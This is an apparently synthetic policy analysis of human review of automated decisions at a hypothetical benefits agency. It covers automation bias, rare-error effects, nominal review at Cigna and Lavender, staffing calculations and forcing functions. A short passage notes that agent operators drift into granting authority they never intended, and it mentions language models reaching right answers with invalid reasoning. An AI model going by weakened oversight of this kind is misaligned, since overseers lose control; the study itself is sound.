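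A reviewer can't judge an answer by the quality of its explanation alone. The system may be wrong for a plausible reason, which would reassure the reviewer, or right for a bad reason. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that 31.6% of a language model's correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid reasoning, after the model was trained on school mathematics. A reviewer who vetoed every answer with faulty reasoning would block all of those correct answers.

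Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well when shown only the AI's answers and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after their results were public, and at least one classification is open to dispute. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed one of the five, a study of quiz questions, among the studies where the AI would have done better alone.

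Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the same findings by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and accept the system's answer when checking doesn't seem worth it. If so, an explanation should help most when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to follow and a correct answer matters to the person. The maze results fit this account well. The route saved little effort in a small maze and a lot in a large one, while written directions took too much effort to use.

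The two accounts overlap, because Fok and Weld also accept that an explanation can help by making verification easier. They differ more on motivation, since only the cost-benefit account predicts that people will catch more errors for 50 cents than for 1 cent. But Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy above 90% on the reviews, which nobody could earn by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. Their participants had a reason to check, but highlighted words couldn't settle whether a review was positive, and the explanations didn't help.

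Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that judging reviews may have been too easy for an explanation to save effort, and that the LSAT arguments may have been too hard to follow. They may be right, but their account can explain almost any disappointing result this way unless researchers measure beforehand how much effort the task and the explanation take. In their fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues did measure how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. People gave up more in harder mazes, and more for the drawn route than for written directions, as the account predicts.

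*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) raises a different objection to Fok and Weld. An explanation can be useful without verifying anything if it prompts people to use their own knowledge, for instance by indicating that the model is unreliable. The warning about the unusual apartment helped people correct a wrong price in this way, although it didn't establish the right one. Fok and Weld's claim is therefore too strong if they mean that explanations can help only through verification.

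Both accounts have trouble explaining the result for the physicians' citations, since a citation should make checking easier. The likely explanation is that a source can support an answer that is still wrong. Evidence helps a reviewer catch errors only if it tends to look different when the proposal is wrong, as the name on Ilse Brandt's wage record does. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about language models. It found that their justifications became more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones only with suitable information from outside the model.

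At the benefits agency, both accounts predict that showing the original wage record will help with misfiled wages, because comparing two names takes seconds and can expose the error. They differ on the 2,000 proposals about irregular earnings, where no single record can show whether the proposal is correct. Fok and Weld would expect little from any explanation of the score. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect caseworkers to catch more errors if the agency gave them more time and rewarded accuracy, even with the same explanation.

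The time it takes to read an explanation also matters. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for mistakes in a language model's reasoning said it was too long and repetitive, and some searched the web to check a step. A caseworker with 12 minutes would do better to call the employer than to study several pages of reasoning.

### From the experiments to a benefits office

Most of these participants were crowd workers, and their mistakes didn't cost anyone an income. Caseworkers know the rules better and have more reason to care about the result, but they have a queue of cases to clear. The clinicians' results suggest that expertise alone isn't enough to catch errors.

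The AI systems in these studies were also wrong far more often than most deployed ones, which gave people more reason to keep checking. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the AI made mistakes on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the LSAT questions. In the maze study, it was wrong on 20% of the mazes. In the clinicians' trial, half of the cases with AI help used a biased model. At the agency, 10% of proposals are wrong, or 1% with the better model.

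A high AI error rate also affects how to interpret an accuracy figure. In the 2026 LSAT study, explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points, from 48.5% to 72.5%. The published rates imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so 16 of those points came from agreeing with correct answers and 8 from correcting wrong ones. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have risen by 26 points to 85%, with only 2 points coming from corrections. They would then have been less accurate than the AI alone.

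Some measures reward agreement more directly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports support for the prediction that explanations increase "appropriate reliance", meaning that people follow good advice and reject bad advice. But the only significant gain was in following good advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

Catch rates also depend on which errors the researchers choose. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of the model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The study attributes this to the choice of questions. A vendor could produce a much higher catch rate by testing its explanations on obvious mistakes.

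Fok and Weld also object to scoring each decision by its outcome. As explained in the previous section, a caseworker who knew only Brandt's score would be right to approve the suspension, but a test scored by outcome would still record a missed error. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether a person relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the system's recommendation, given the information available. That is a fairer way to judge the caseworker, but the agency should still count the error against its own system of oversight, since it decided what the caseworker could see.

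### What a deployer should require

Before a deployer credits an explanation with improving oversight, it should have evidence from its own reviewers, working on the kinds of error its system makes. That evidence should meet four conditions:

- **The comparison isolates the explanation.** Both groups of reviewers see the same records and the same score, and only one group sees the explanation. Otherwise the benefit may come from the records.
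- **The results separate right and wrong proposals.** *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, used a suitable design. It compared two kinds of explanation with none, and gave every participant both correct and incorrect advice.
- **Reviewers use the content.** In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons for an AI's insulin doses without telling the clinicians. If caseworkers decide practice cases in the same way with shuffled reasons, the explanation is probably only reassuring them.
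- **Ratings don't count as results.** On beer reviews, 70% of Bansal and colleagues' participants found the AI useful when an expert had chosen the phrases it highlighted, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Their accuracy was not significantly better.

The agency can then calculate whether the explanation is worth having. With 1,000 wrong proposals in 10,000, each percentage point added to the catch rate is worth €20,000 a month, and each point added to the false veto rate costs €27,000. An extra minute of reading per file costs about €8,300. An explanation that raises the catch rate by five points and takes two minutes to read would gain the agency about €83,000 a month, if the false veto rate stayed the same.

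The list of principal factors is the part of Brandt's one-page file that most needs testing, because explanations of that kind have the weakest record of helping reviewers catch errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding such details until the user asks for them, although they did not test this. The agency could compare the full page with one that shows only the wage record, the phone numbers and the known faults. Until it has a result, it should keep using a catch rate of 60% in its calculations.

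## Why reviewers approve without checking

The wage record with Moreau's name on it can help Ilse Brandt only if a caseworker looks at it. Reviewers often approve proposals without looking at the evidence, partly because of how human attention works and partly because employers give them little time to check and little reason to disagree.

### Automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, divides automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker approves Brandt's suspension because the score is 0.91. An omission error is missing a problem that the system didn't flag, as when a caseworker checks the flagged wage but overlooks an unmarked exempt payment.

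In an experiment by Skitka, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while those without it missed 0.18. In another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

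Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency that looked only at total accuracy would approve of the aid and miss the new errors.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Telling caseworkers that a model is fallible may therefore do little if they also believe they can leave the checking to the model.

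Three further experiments tested whether people fail to see the contrary evidence or see it and dismiss it. Participants read scenarios about a plane, a car and a nuclear plant that showed the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side and stated how reliable each was. They showed no general preference for the computer and tended to follow the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that automation bias comes mostly from not looking at the other evidence. This is encouraging for the agency, which can put the wage record next to the score. But caseworkers have a queue of cases to get through, so they may look less carefully than participants who had nothing else to do.

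In the scenarios, people also leaned towards action when one source recommended doing something and the other recommended doing nothing, especially if inaction seemed dangerous. The benefits agency's model only recommends action, so a caseworker who worries mainly about overpayments may lean towards approving its recommendations. In the car scenario, the preference disappeared when acting put the participant at risk, but a wrongful suspension puts only the claimant at risk, not the caseworker.

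Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and gave competition for attention a central role. People monitor automation poorly when they have other tasks to do at the same time. The review found the problem in both experts and beginners, and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias.

Skitka had tested several such measures on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did showing the word "verify" with every instruction or telling students in training that they must verify. Only explaining automation bias to them helped, cutting the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it had no effect on omissions. Parasuraman and Manzey are therefore right that training doesn't prevent the bias,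 although it can reduce part of it. The result for pairs is a reason to be cautious about relying on a second reviewer, but the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so someone with no other task might do better.

Police officers have shown a similar bias in real operations. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were, even though nobody had ordered them to follow the system.

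### Rare errors

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. About 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital's readers had missed.

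The radiologists could still recognise cancer, but people who rarely find anything tend to demand stronger evidence before reporting something and to stop searching sooner. This usually reduces false alarms too. In the study, false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, though the difference could be due to chance.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists read the images at work in one condition and in a laboratory in the other. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, which would have worked against the result.

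The effect also appears in people without medical training. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the cases contain one. The same paper describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect. Pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down both failed, and the only method that worked also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, calls the effect "particularly stubborn" and notes that it also occurs in airport screeners and drivers.

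In Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment, described earlier, people shown mostly smooth galaxies made the opposite error, calling too many of them not smooth. Caseworkers who know that most proposals are correct probably behave more like the radiologists, but the agency would have to measure this.

An earlier section assumed that caseworkers would be just as good at catching errors after an upgrade cut wrong proposals from 1,000 to 100. Suppose instead that their catch rate and false veto rate fell in the same proportions as in the mammogram study. They would catch about 48 of the 100 errors instead of 60, and block about 367 correct suspensions instead of 495. The veto's monthly loss would shrink from €128,500 to about €115,000, because the agency would save more on overpayments than the extra wrongful suspensions cost. Evans and colleagues call this kind of caution adaptive in most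 situations, but at the agency 12 more people a month would wrongly lose their income.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may check some people's cases less carefully than others'. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe one form of this as "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In experiments published in 2023, they gave Dutch participants predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

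In the first experiment, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. The second experiment had the same result, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants.

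The null result on automation bias in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch study doesn't contradict Skitka's experiments, because they made different comparisons. Skitka compared people who had an automated aid with people who had no advice, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a person. Caseworkers who accepted all advice from both the model and a colleague would show no automation bias in the Dutch study, even though they would be approving cases without checking them.

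There is also some evidence of selective treatment outside the laboratory. Green cites studies of US courts in which judges' discretion added bias, because they made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

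The applicants were real people who had already done a task. Job applicants had added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. Loan applicants had received money and decided how much to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

Some professionals decided alone, while the rest received recommendations from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" system ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

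The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they had favoured women over men. With the fair system that difference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women instead. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair system did not reduce bias over nationality.

The professionals in the experiment did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. Neither the fair AI nor the generic one made people's choices depend more on their own discriminatory preferences.

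A high rate of disagreement is poor evidence that reviewers are correcting discrimination. These professionals rejected the AI's advice very often, but it still influenced enough of their choices to reverse the direction of the gender bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. This was a small sample of volunteers, but their answers suggest that some reviewers approve a discriminatory recommendation because they think their employer wants it.

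An experiment at the University of Washington found stronger agreement. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Their choices mirrored the AI's bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could not tell from an individual case that a biased recommendation was wrong, and could have detected the bias only by looking for a pattern.

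### The effort of disagreeing

Reviewers may also approve a case because a veto would make more work for them. *Bias in the Loop* tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Participants who had to correct any figure they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people favourable to it.

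The benefits agency could create the same problem by making a caseworker recalculate the award after every veto. Its specification avoids this by sending vetoed cases to other staff.

Reviewers of long or technical work also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed the automated tests. Both assumptions save time and are often right, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake.

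Checking can lapse so gradually that nobody decides to stop. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on 14 expert interviews, reports that as agents prove useful, their operators read outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over authority they never meant to give. The interviews don't show how common this is, but they fit the falling rate of blocked commands in Anthropic's test.

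### Three institutions where checking was rare

In experiments, participants at least have time to look at the evidence, but some institutions seem to have organised the work so that reviewers couldn't check properly or had good reason not to.

Officers in Poland's job centres could change the category that the profiling system described earlier gave to an unemployed person. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The reasons they gave included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. The labour ministry defended profiling as a way to match help to people's needs, but the government abandoned it in 2019 after criticism from the state auditor and a ruling by the Constitutional Tribunal.

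The officers' explanations are better evidence of nominal oversight than the low rate of changes, because none of the explanations concerns the merits of the case. The low rate doesn't prove that the officers were wrong to agree.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on software that the US health insurer Cigna used to pick out claims where the treatment didn't match a list of approved diagnoses. A company doctor had to sign each denial. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the benefits agency's 12 minutes per case, the work would have taken 60,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors submitted the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

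Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests and that, since the review happened after treatment, nobody was refused care. Patients could still be billed, however, and this response doesn't explain how a doctor could assess a case in 1.2 seconds. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors would seldom have learned about their mistakes.

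**Israeli military targeting.** In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people. A human had to approve each target before a strike. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew, from checking a sample, that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

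The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from testimony, not from logs like Cigna's, so outsiders can't tell how typical it was. If the account is accurate, the check could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman, and a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass.

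Automation bias explains little about the Cigna case, because even a sceptical doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. It may have mattered more in Poland, where some officers trusted the computer, though they also had to consider what their supervisors would think. An institution that responds to review times like Cigna's only by training its reviewers to be more alert has misunderstood the cause.

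### The moral crumple zone

When a wrong decision becomes public, the reviewer's name is on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Similarly, Elish argues, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

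One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed operator error, although the display had misled them.

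In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the predictable loss of attention in someone who monitors a machine that usually works. The driver could have braked and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly.

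The benefits agency would create a moral crumple zone if it gave caseworkers 15 seconds per file and then disciplined whoever had approved Brandt's suspension.

The threat of blame can make reviewers less careful. A caseworker who wrongly vetoes a suspension was alone in disagreeing with the model and has to explain the overpayment, while one who wrongly approves a suspension can point to the score. Most wrongful suspensions never reach the newspapers, so approving is safer for the caseworker in almost every case, even though the same caseworker may be blamed if a scandal breaks. This fits Albright's results on bail judges, described earlier.

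### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also distrust a system too much. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes. Participants usually saw a series of forecasts, some of them wrong, rather than the single error that summaries of the research often describe.

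People can distrust an AI without seeing it make an error. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received no feedback on whether the AI was right, yet they ignored much of its advice. Most would have earned more by following it every time.

The kind of error may matter too. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, note that in earlier research, false alarms and missed events had different effects on whether people act on a system's alerts and whether they rely on it when it gives no alert. The agency's caseworkers see the wrong proposals they catch, but they never see the ineligible claimants the model overlooked. The only mistakes they see are therefore false alarms, and they could gradually come to doubt correct proposals as a result.

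Whether complacency or distrust among caseworkers costs more depends on how often the model is wrong. The table uses the agency's earlier costs and invented rates for complacent and distrustful caseworkers.

| Caseworkers | Catch rate | False veto rate | Net result with 1,000 wrong proposals | Net result with 100 wrong proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed so far | 60% | 5% | Gain of €965,000 | Loss of €128,500 |
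| Complacent | 30% | 2% | Gain of €446,000 | Loss of €99,400 |
| Distrustful | 75% | 20% | Gain of €860,000 | Loss of €544,000 |

Complacency costs the agency about five times as much as distrust with the current model, but distrust would cost far more with the better one. Distrustful caseworkers would then block 1,980 correct suspensions a month to prevent 75 wrong ones. A manager who sees that cost may press caseworkers to veto less. If they became complacent as a result, the number of people wrongly suspended each month would rise from 25 to 70.

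## Arranging the reviewer's work

A manager can't eliminate automation bias, but does control how long caseworkers have for each file and what happens to them after a veto. Enough time is the first priority, because the other measures do little for a caseworker who doesn't have time to open the file.

### Timing the work and hiring for it

Before setting a staffing budget, the agency should find out how long a proper check takes. It can give experienced caseworkers old suspensions whose correct outcomes it has since established, tell them to check thoroughly with no quota, and record how long they take and how many errors they find.

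Staffing should be based on the average time per file, including the slow cases. If 80% of files take 8 minutes and the other 20% take 28 because they need a phone call, the average is 12 minutes. A manager who planned for the typical 8 minutes would provide only two-thirds of the hours needed, and caseworkers would probably make up the time by skipping the calls.

*10,000 files × 12 minutes = 2,000 hours*

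*2,000 hours ÷ 120 review hours per person = 16.7, or 17 people*

Each reviewer's 120 hours a month exclude leave, training, meetings and breaks. Over 20 working days, that is six hours, or 30 files, a day.

At one minute per file, the same list takes 167 hours, and two people are enough. An inspector can also calculate the time available per file from the number of staff and the caseload, without opening any files. If the agency employs two caseworkers, they have 240 hours for 10,000 files, or 86 seconds per file, and written procedures cannot make up for the lack of time.

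Using two caseworkers instead of 2,000 hours of review would save the agency €88,000 a month. Even if they could achieve the 20% catch rate assumed earlier while spending 86 seconds per file instead of 2.4 minutes, another 400 claimants a month would wrongly lose their income, at a cost of €800,000. If they also blocked no correct suspensions, that would save only €135,000.

The agency should also limit the model's proposals to the number its reviewers can check. Seventeen people can check 10,200 files a month. If someone lowers the threshold and the model proposes 13,000 suspensions, the time per file falls to 9.4 minutes, even though no one decided to review less carefully. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight work. A workload limit per shift suits the agency better than a time limit per file, which would cut short the cases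 that need a call.

Some of the best evidence that time matters comes from patent offices. Each promotion typically cuts a US patent examiner's time per application by 10 to 15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promotion may change other things too, such as how closely the examiner is supervised. But an examiner who can't find and state a reason to refuse in the time allowed is supposed to grant the patent, which puts them in much the same position as a caseworker at the agency who approves unless something looks wrong.

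The experimental evidence is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, notes that findings on time pressure and automation bias conflict, and that the effect may depend on the task. In *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment on AI-extracted emissions figures, people who spent longer missed fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A caseworker who doesn't know that back payments are exempt won't learn this just by having more time.

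### Making a veto as easy as an approval

Caseworkers should be able to veto automated decisions without asking permission, and their job description should say so. That may not be enough. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority warned in its 2025 draft guidance that assessors with formal authority to overrule an algorithm can still meet obstacles in practice.

The software can be one of those obstacles. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration decisions and enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests, reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the UK's data protection regulator, the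 ICO, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject one when the action isn't appropriate. Both accounts can be true, since an official with a backlog may want to follow that encouragement but still accept a recommendation because doing so takes less writing.

As the previous section reported, participants in *Bias in the Loop* accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for anything they flagged. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. On the agency's earlier figures, paperwork that lowered both the catch rate and the false veto rate by one percentage point would save a little money.

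The agency should make vetoing a decision as easy as approving it. Extra paperwork discourages justified vetoes as well as mistaken ones, and only the claimant suffers when a caseworker drops a justified veto. If caseworkers are vetoing correct decisions, showing them better evidence on the review page is a more precise remedy.

The agency's specification already requires one line naming the record checked, whatever the answer. Writing this line for the 8,950 approvals takes about 50 hours a month, at 20 seconds each. No experiment described here isolates the effect of such a rule, and caseworkers will soon learn to paste "wage record checked" into every file. It would be better to require a fact that they can get only by opening the record. For example, a caseworker who had to type the name printed on Ilse Brandt's wage record would type "J. Moreau" and could notice that the names don't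 match.

### Targets and blame

Productivity targets can openly penalize reviewers for disagreeing with an algorithm. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, which draws on documents obtained by the news site STAT, the company told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's projection, and narrowed this to 1% in 2023. If the 1% target applies to a case manager's total, 50 patients with projected stays of 20 days each leave 10 spare days. One patient who needs two more weeks would exceed that.

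An *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that staff who deviated from the projections were disciplined and dismissed. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports NaviHealth's reply that nobody uses the algorithm to make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". But holding staff to within 1% of the projections suggests that the company meant them to follow those estimates.

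Other targets discourage vetoes indirectly. Australian officials were formally responsible for validating Robodebt's debt notices, but the EDPS briefing reports that performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. A files-per-hour target at the benefits agency would have the same effect, because a file with a phone call takes as long as three and a half files without one, and a caseworker who investigates would look slow.

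Paying reviewers for accuracy is another option, but a small bonus may do nothing. In *Bias in the Loop*, half of the participants could win £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and the bonus made no meaningful difference. They may have thought it was out of reach, or may already have been doing their best. The larger payments in the maze experiment did help. Because the evidence is mixed, the agency should deal with the penalties first.

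Reviewers also need protection when a veto proves wrong. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, has a rule worth copying. It requires companies that organise work through an app to employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee and override their automated decisions. It also protects those people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. As worded, the protection doesn't depend on whether the override was correct.

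A good veto will often turn out to be wrong. If the evidence in a file gives a 20% chance that the suspension is a mistake, the caseworker should veto it, because a veto becomes worthwhile at about 13%. Yet four out of five such vetoes will block a correct suspension. A manager who disciplines caseworkers for those four will teach them to veto only when they are nearly certain.

The agency should therefore judge caseworkers by whether they opened the relevant records and made a reasonable decision based on what they found. The EDPS checklist calls for a root-cause analysis after failures instead of looking for someone to blame. After a wrongful suspension, this means first asking whether the page showed the misfiled wage and whether the caseworker had time to call, and then why they approved the suspension.

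### Answering before seeing the score

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. They showed 199 crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The others were given one of three "cognitive forcing functions", interruptions meant to prompt deliberate thought. Some of them had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, others had to wait 30 seconds for it, and the rest had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

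| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated the system as complex, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people with a forcing function were right less often when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%), so the interruptions may have made them more willing to reject good suggestions too. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others.

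Buçinca and colleagues stress that forcing functions reduce user satisfaction, basing this on their finding that people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The direct comparison gives weaker evidence. People found the forcing functions more complex, but their slightly lower ratings for trust and willingness to use the system could be due to chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload users and reduce their performance. Some people may also benefit less than others. On the full task in Buçinca and colleagues' study, which included choosing the replacement, only participants who enjoy mental effort improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

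The participants were crowd workers in a session of about 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts for months. It may also overstate the problem, since *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did a task from their own job. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments offer some indirect support for answering first. The harm from seeing the model's formula disappeared in the experiment where participants estimated every price beforehand.

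The benefits agency can't copy the design exactly. Buçinca and colleagues' participants didn't know what the AI would suggest, but every file on the caseworkers' list is there because the model proposed a suspension. Hiding the score removes only part of the influence. The agency can still make caseworkers commit themselves on the facts:

1. The software shows the original wage record, the contact details and the known faults, but no score or principal factors.
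2. The caseworker answers the question on the page, such as whether Ilse Brandt's income was above the limit in May, with "yes", "no" or "can't tell yet".
3. The software reveals the score and the factors.
4. The caseworker makes any further checks and then approves or vetoes.

The software should store both answers. The EDPS briefing recommends an initial decision partly because it makes automation bias easier to detect. If a caseworker answers "no", sees the score of 0.91, and then approves the suspension without new evidence, the agency knows that the score changed the caseworker's mind.

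If this procedure adds a minute to each file, it takes another 167 hours and costs about €8,300 a month. It would pay for itself if the catch rate rose by about half a percentage point and the false veto rate stayed the same. The agency would need 19 caseworkers instead of 17, though, so it should time its staff using the procedure they will follow. A compulsory 30-second wait would be cheaper because it would add only 83 hours a month, but caseworkers would spend that time looking at an empty screen.

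### Training, rotation and the workshops on overseers' work

Training should concentrate on the errors that caseworkers can't work out for themselves. The low catch rate for rule-based errors in *Bias in the Loop* suggests starting with exempt payments and irregular earnings rather than name checks, which almost anyone can do. The EDPS briefing cites research in which direct exposure to a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, general warnings helped only partly.

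A practice set should contain both past errors and correct proposals, with feedback after each file, so that caseworkers don't simply learn to veto. It is unclear whether the order of the files matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. But in *Bias in the Loop*, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. The agency should also repeat the training when the vendor updates the model.

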